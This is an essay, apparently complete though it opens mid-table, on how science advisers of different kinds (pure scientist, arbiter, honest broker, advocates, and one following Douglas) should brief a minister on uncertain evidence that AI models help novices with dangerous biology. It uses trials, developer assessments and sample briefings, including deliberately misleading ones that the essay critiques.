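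| Anthropic on Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | The developer | It could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon | How much it would help someone with no training |
| Anthropic on Sonnet 5, 2026 | The developer | It gives limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability, though this is uncertain | What more capable models can do |
| Reflection on Beam, November 2026 | The developer | The results were not statistically significant | The trial compared Beam with a rival model, and only on written plans |
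| Rodriguez and colleagues, November 2026 | SecureBio and the think tank RAND | The 2025 models made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make | Whether novices succeed more often with the newer models |

A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares the laboratory trial with the on-screen study and suggests that AI may help much more with analysis on a computer than with physical work. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models, although Reflection says it has begun some.

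The adviser also has to find out what the minister means by "materially", because the same trial can support "probably" or "probably not" depending on the meaning. Hong and colleagues estimate an 85 per cent chance that the 2025 models made novices more likely, by any amount, to succeed on a typical task. If "materially" means one and a half times as likely, a rough calculation from the published interval puts the chance at about 40 per cent, and if it means twice as likely, at about 13 per cent. The calculation assumes that the logarithm of the ratio of success rates follows a bell curve, which also gives the published 85 per cent.

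### The pure scientist and the science arbiter

A pure scientist does not write to the minister. She publishes, and the closest thing to a briefing is her abstract.

> In the trial, 5.2 per cent of novices with access to AI models completed a sequence of laboratory tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those without access. The difference was not statistically significant. A later analysis of all the tasks suggested that access had a modest benefit. Few participants completed the sequence, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

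This is accurate, but it doesn't mention that companies have since released better models or recommend what a government should do. Whoever summarises it for the minister will decide what it means, and may stop after the first sentence. The real researchers did more. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains the trial in plain language and calls it a "snapshot" of mid-2025.

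A science arbiter answers the factual question.

> Nobody has tested current models directly. In the best trial, models from mid-2025 did not significantly raise the share of untrained people who completed the core tasks. The best estimate is that they made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could be from 0.74 to 2.62. Newer models give better advice, so the effect may be larger now, but we cannot say by how much. Whether to act is your decision.

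The minister now knows how uncertain the answer is and how old the trial is. But the arbiter answered only one of her two questions, and didn't mention something she didn't know to ask about: no trial can settle the matter in time. One of the trial's co-authors points out that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release (METR, 2026). The eight-week trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and companies launched four leading models while it was under way. A minister who doesn't know this may wait for better evidence and find that the model has already been released.

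### The honest broker

An honest broker would give the arbiter's summary of the evidence and then continue.

> A new trial could show how much current models help, but not before the next release. You have at least five options, and you can combine them.

| Option | If AI helps novices a lot | If it helps them little | Possible before the next release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the companies' own safeguards | They stop some misuse, but only at companies that have them | Nothing lost | Yes |
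| Pay for a trial of current models | The government learns the size of the problem, but late | It spends about $2 million on a useful reassurance | No |
| Require developers to share their biology tests with officials first | Officials get some warning, if the tests are good | Some extra paperwork | Only if companies agree to it voluntarily |
| Require suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA | Screening stops some attempts, whichever AI model people used | It still guards against people who don't use AI | Probably not |
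| Ask developers to delay the release until a trial reports | It prevents harm from that model for a while | Medical researchers wait for a useful tool | Only if the companies agree |

The effects in the table are the broker's own judgements, except the price of a trial, which is roughly the $1.9 million that METR gives for Active Site's trial. Some of the options are already partly in place. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust* (2026). The United States has imposed new rules on orders for synthetic DNA. Biosecurity experts gave the rules tempered praise, according to a report in *Science* listed by Homeland Security Newswire.

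A careful broker would also ask whether the developer will let people download the next model. METR's contributor argues that a government can tolerate some delay in the evidence if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied, so the case for acting before the evidence arrives is stronger for downloadable models.

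The broker's five options include no way to respond to an attack, such as faster detection of outbreaks, perhaps because an AI specialist wrote them. A public health official would probably have listed such measures first. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND warns that no single safeguard can prevent misuse, and suggests restricting access, screening the ingredients, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks.

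The same article describes Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which could run the trial in the second option. The government is giving it £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. If the companies would help pay for tests of their own models, the broker should say so next to that option.

### The advocates

An open advocate recommends one course.

> I recommend that you require developers to limit advanced biological help to vetted users before the next release. The best trial found no significant effect from the 2025 models, and I may be wrong about current ones. But newer models give better advice, and you could lift a mistaken restriction within months. I have campaigned for this rule for two years. Biologists who would lose access disagree with me, and you should hear from them. I would withdraw the recommendation if a trial of current models ruled out an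 increase in success of more than a quarter.

This briefing gives the minister the strongest evidence against the recommendation, the adviser's history and a result that would change the adviser's mind. It omits nearly every other policy. It also doesn't explain why "more than a quarter" is the right limit, which the minister ought to ask. An equally honest advocate who thinks restrictions would slow work on vaccines could use the same evidence to recommend waiting.

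A stealth advocate who opposes restrictions might write this.

> The science is clear. In the largest randomised trial of its kind, AI gave untrained people no advantage in the laboratory. People with AI did slightly worse. There is no scientific basis for new restrictions before the next release.

The briefing reports a null result as proof of safety. Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, which means only that chance could explain the result. The trial would have missed a real doubling of the odds nearly two times out of three. "Slightly worse" refers to four people rather than five. The adviser leaves out the later analysis, the age of the models and the newer assessments, then treats a claim about policy as though it followed from a claim about evidence.

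Someone who wants restrictions can mislead the minister just as easily.

> Research shows that AI makes untrained people four times better at dangerous biology. The science requires action before the next release.

The figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose participants answered questions on a screen. An adviser on this side would also be wrong to dismiss the laboratory trial as too small to matter, because its results make a very large effect from the 2025 models unlikely. METR's contributor says that the result surprised most of the experts and that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

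An adviser who has one page and copies the first sentence of an abstract may produce the first stealth briefing by accident. A short and accurate sentence for that page would be "The best trial found no clear effect from 2025 models, but it could have missed a moderate one, and newer models are better."

### The adviser who follows Douglas

This adviser decides how sure she needs to be by comparing the two possible mistakes, and tells the minister how she did it.

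> The evidence is strong enough for you to plan on the assumption that current models make dangerous biology materially easier for untrained people. By "materially" I mean at least doubling their chance of success. I put the probability of this at 30 per cent. The 2025 trial implies about 13 per cent for the models of that time, and I raised that figure because newer models give better advice. I consider 30 per cent enough because I think missing a real danger would be four times as bad as a few months of needless restrictions.

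With that ratio, the threshold is 20 per cent. The minister can also work out when the claim fails. At a probability of 30 per cent, it holds if she thinks a missed danger is more than two and a third times as bad as a false alarm. If she thinks the two are equally bad, she should disregard the adviser's first sentence.

The rise from 13 to 30 per cent is the weakest part of the briefing. It rests on a judgement about how much a novice's work improves when a model gives better advice, and no study has measured that. The adviser should say that this judgement is her own.

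A four-to-one ratio may be reasonable for a few months of vetting, but not for a ban on all biological uses of AI, which would harm medicine. The adviser could give a separate threshold for each measure, but that requires a list of measures, and drawing up that list is the honest broker's job.

A company scientist who reversed the ratio would need a probability of 80 per cent and would call the same evidence insufficient. Both advisers should therefore give the minister their probabilities and ratios.

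### What each adviser owes

The author of each briefing has different duties in handling evidence, except that the stealth advocate has the same duties as the open advocate. The stealth advocate's row therefore shows how she breaks them.

| Role | Look for | Check | Be sure before asserting | Disclose | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Earlier studies of the same question | Her own data and analysis | As sure as her field requires, usually the 5 per cent significance level | Methods, funders, and how large an effect the study could have missed | Her paper, if she finds an error |
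| Science arbiter | All relevant studies, including developers' unpublished tests | The interval behind each headline figure, and which models the researchers used | Equally sure for "AI helps" and "AI does not help", or else she gives a range | The age of the tests, and what nobody has studied | Her answer, for as long as the minister may rely on it |
| Honest broker | The same studies, plus policies from outside her field and the people who would bear their costs | What each policy achieved where a government has tried it | Not very sure to list an option, but much surer to say that it works | Who wrote the list, what they left out and why | The list, when an option appears or stops being possible |
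| Open advocate | The best evidence against her recommendation | The studies that help her, as strictly as those that don't | Sure enough by a standard that she states | Her preference, her interests and what would change her mind | Her recommendation, as publicly as she made it |
| Stealth advocate | Only evidence that helps her | Only the other side's studies | As sure as suits the policy | Everything except her preference | Only errors that hurt her side |
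| Adviser who follows Douglas | Evidence on the harm from each mistake, as well as on the danger | How earlier researchers settled doubtful cases | Above a threshold that she sets from the two harms | The probability, the threshold and the reasons for both | The claim, if the probability or the harms change |

Checking takes the most work. Hong and colleagues' records credited 56 participants in the AI group with passing the planning stage of one task, which suggested that they failed at later stages. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had chosen an approach that could have worked. The models' mistakes may therefore have caused many of the failures that some readers had attributed to inexperience. A minister's adviser can't read 77 notebooks, and the role of arbiter doesn't require it, but she should know that the raw records exist and ask whether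 anyone independent has looked at them.

### When her own estimate differs from the panel's

Suppose a government panel estimates a 15 per cent chance that current models double a novice's success, while its chair privately estimates 40 per cent. A minister who would act at 25 per cent needs to hear both figures. The chair should present the panel's estimate first, then her own, and explain why they differ. If she gives only her own, the minister may think the whole panel shares it, while giving only the panel's would withhold a judgement the minister might want. A panel that follows the British code can publish her reasons as a minority view.

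How the chair should handle the gap depends on its cause. If she has seen results that the panel hasn't, she should take them to the panel, or tell the minister that confidential results exist and that the panel needs access to them. If she has read the same papers and trusts one of them more, she should say which. But if she finds the prospect of an attack more frightening than her colleagues do, that is a reason for acting at a lower probability, and she should not change the figure.

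She should also write down her estimate and the date. Before the 2025 trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of people with AI and 12 per cent of people without it would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5 and 7 per cent, so the forecasts were far too alarming. If the adviser keeps a record, she can learn whether her own estimates are any better.

### When experts split

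Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks that current chatbots have had a fairly small net effect on biological risk, according to a New York Times analysis relayed by the Greek news site Enikos. By contrast, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns officials not to count on lack of laboratory experience to stop people from doing harm. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that a "societal-scale bioweapon incident" was possible within a year.

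An adviser should not average these views, because the experts are partly answering different questions. Endy described today's chatbots, and he expects that models trained directly on biological data could change the situation. Jia and colleagues discuss how much protection inexperience gives, and Hausenloy makes a forecast. Some of the disagreement disappears once the adviser attaches a date and a type of model to each opinion.

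The remaining disagreement is partly about motives. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. Somebody could accept that AI doubles a novice's chance of success and still think an attack unlikely, because hardly anyone wants to carry one out. No laboratory trial can measure how many people want to. Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) is mainly about the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and the real-world risk. An adviser who reports a disagreement should therefore say which part of it a new trial could settle.

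She should also be careful when counting how many sources agree. SecureBio's staff helped to write the on-screen study, the rereading of the trial and the essay by Jia and colleagues, and Hausenloy also co-wrote the on-screen study. The trial's co-author at METR wrote the commentary on it. Few people do this work, so the overlap is no reason to distrust any of them, but a minister who hears of five alarming or reassuring sources should know if they come from two or three groups.

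### When the finding goes out of date

Suppose the adviser accurately told the minister in a March 2026 note, soon after the trial came out, that mid-2025 models had shown no significant effect. By November, Anthropic had published its judgement of Mythos 5.1, and Rodriguez and colleagues had reported that newer models avoid the old mistakes. The minister may still be relying on the March note, and she won't know it is out of date unless the adviser tells her.

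The adviser owes her a correction as short and as prominent as the original. It should say that the finding about 2025 models is still sound, but the assumption that current models are much the same is not. The adviser should not overcorrect, either. Rodriguez and colleagues examined old conversations and the quality of the models' advice. They did not watch new novices at work, so they can say only that a new trial might find a larger effect.

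She can make this easier by putting an expiry date on the first note, such as "valid until a developer releases a clearly better model, or until September, whichever comes first". METR's contributor wants researchers to run such trials about every six months, and she could update the note after each one.

The adviser has a more urgent duty if the minister has told parliament that "trials show AI doesn't help terrorists", which was already wrong in March. The adviser should tell the minister's office the same day and ask for a correction on the record, because keeping quiet would repeat the mistake at L'Aquila. If the minister refuses, an independent adviser in Britain may explain the evidence in public under the 2010 Principles.

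### Pielke's test, and where the roles fail

Pielke reserves the roles of pure scientist and science arbiter for decisions where people share values and uncertainty is low. Uncertainty is clearly high here, and people who all fear a biological attack will disagree about how much research to give up to prevent one. Restricting biological help from AI could slow research on diseases. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use, told The Irish Times that the information for making a weapon is also the information for making a vaccine. An adviser who considers only the shared fear of an attack could easily mistake the case for tornado politics, where people give up very little by sheltering in a basement.

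So the case fails both conditions, and Pielke's test calls for an honest broker or open advocates. The case also meets most of his criteria for needing a broker, because the options are unclear, the subject requires unusual expertise and the politics could still shift. However, the test applies to the whole decision. The minister's first question, on its own, needs an arbiter, and a broker who skips it will be listing remedies without knowing the size of the problem.

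An adviser working alone would struggle in most of these roles. As a pure scientist she is no help to a minister with a deadline. As an arbiter she would need to know virology, statistics and AI testing, and in a private meeting she would find it hard not to answer if the minister asked what she would do. As a broker she would tend to list the remedies of her own field. If she is an open advocate, the minister hears only one side unless somebody invites the other, and if she is a stealth advocate, nobody else may see the note. The approach that follows Douglas suits her better, because the minister can question her about her values on the spot. But she would have to estimate the burden of restrictions on hospitals and laboratories she knows little about.

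A committee has expertise that one person lacks, but it takes time, and its best-informed members may work for the developers. If it only publishes papers, it isn't advising anybody. As an arbiter, it may still be drafting when the next model comes out. As a broker, it may add options until the list is useless, or drop the most drastic one, a delay, so that no member quits. A committee can also recommend a policy openly, as the Warnock commission did, but the minority needs space to explain its dissent. It can become a stealth advocate without any member intending it if they all share an unstated assumption.

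Douglas's method creates a further problem for a committee. Suppose three members agree that there is a 30 per cent chance that current models double a novice's success. One thinks a missed danger is as bad as a false alarm, another thinks it is four times as bad, and the third thinks it is nine times as bad. Their thresholds for calling the evidence sufficient are therefore 50, 20 and 10 per cent, and the committee votes two to one that it is sufficient. A minister who reads the result would reasonably conclude that the scientists disagree about the evidence, when they disagree only about how bad a missed danger would be.
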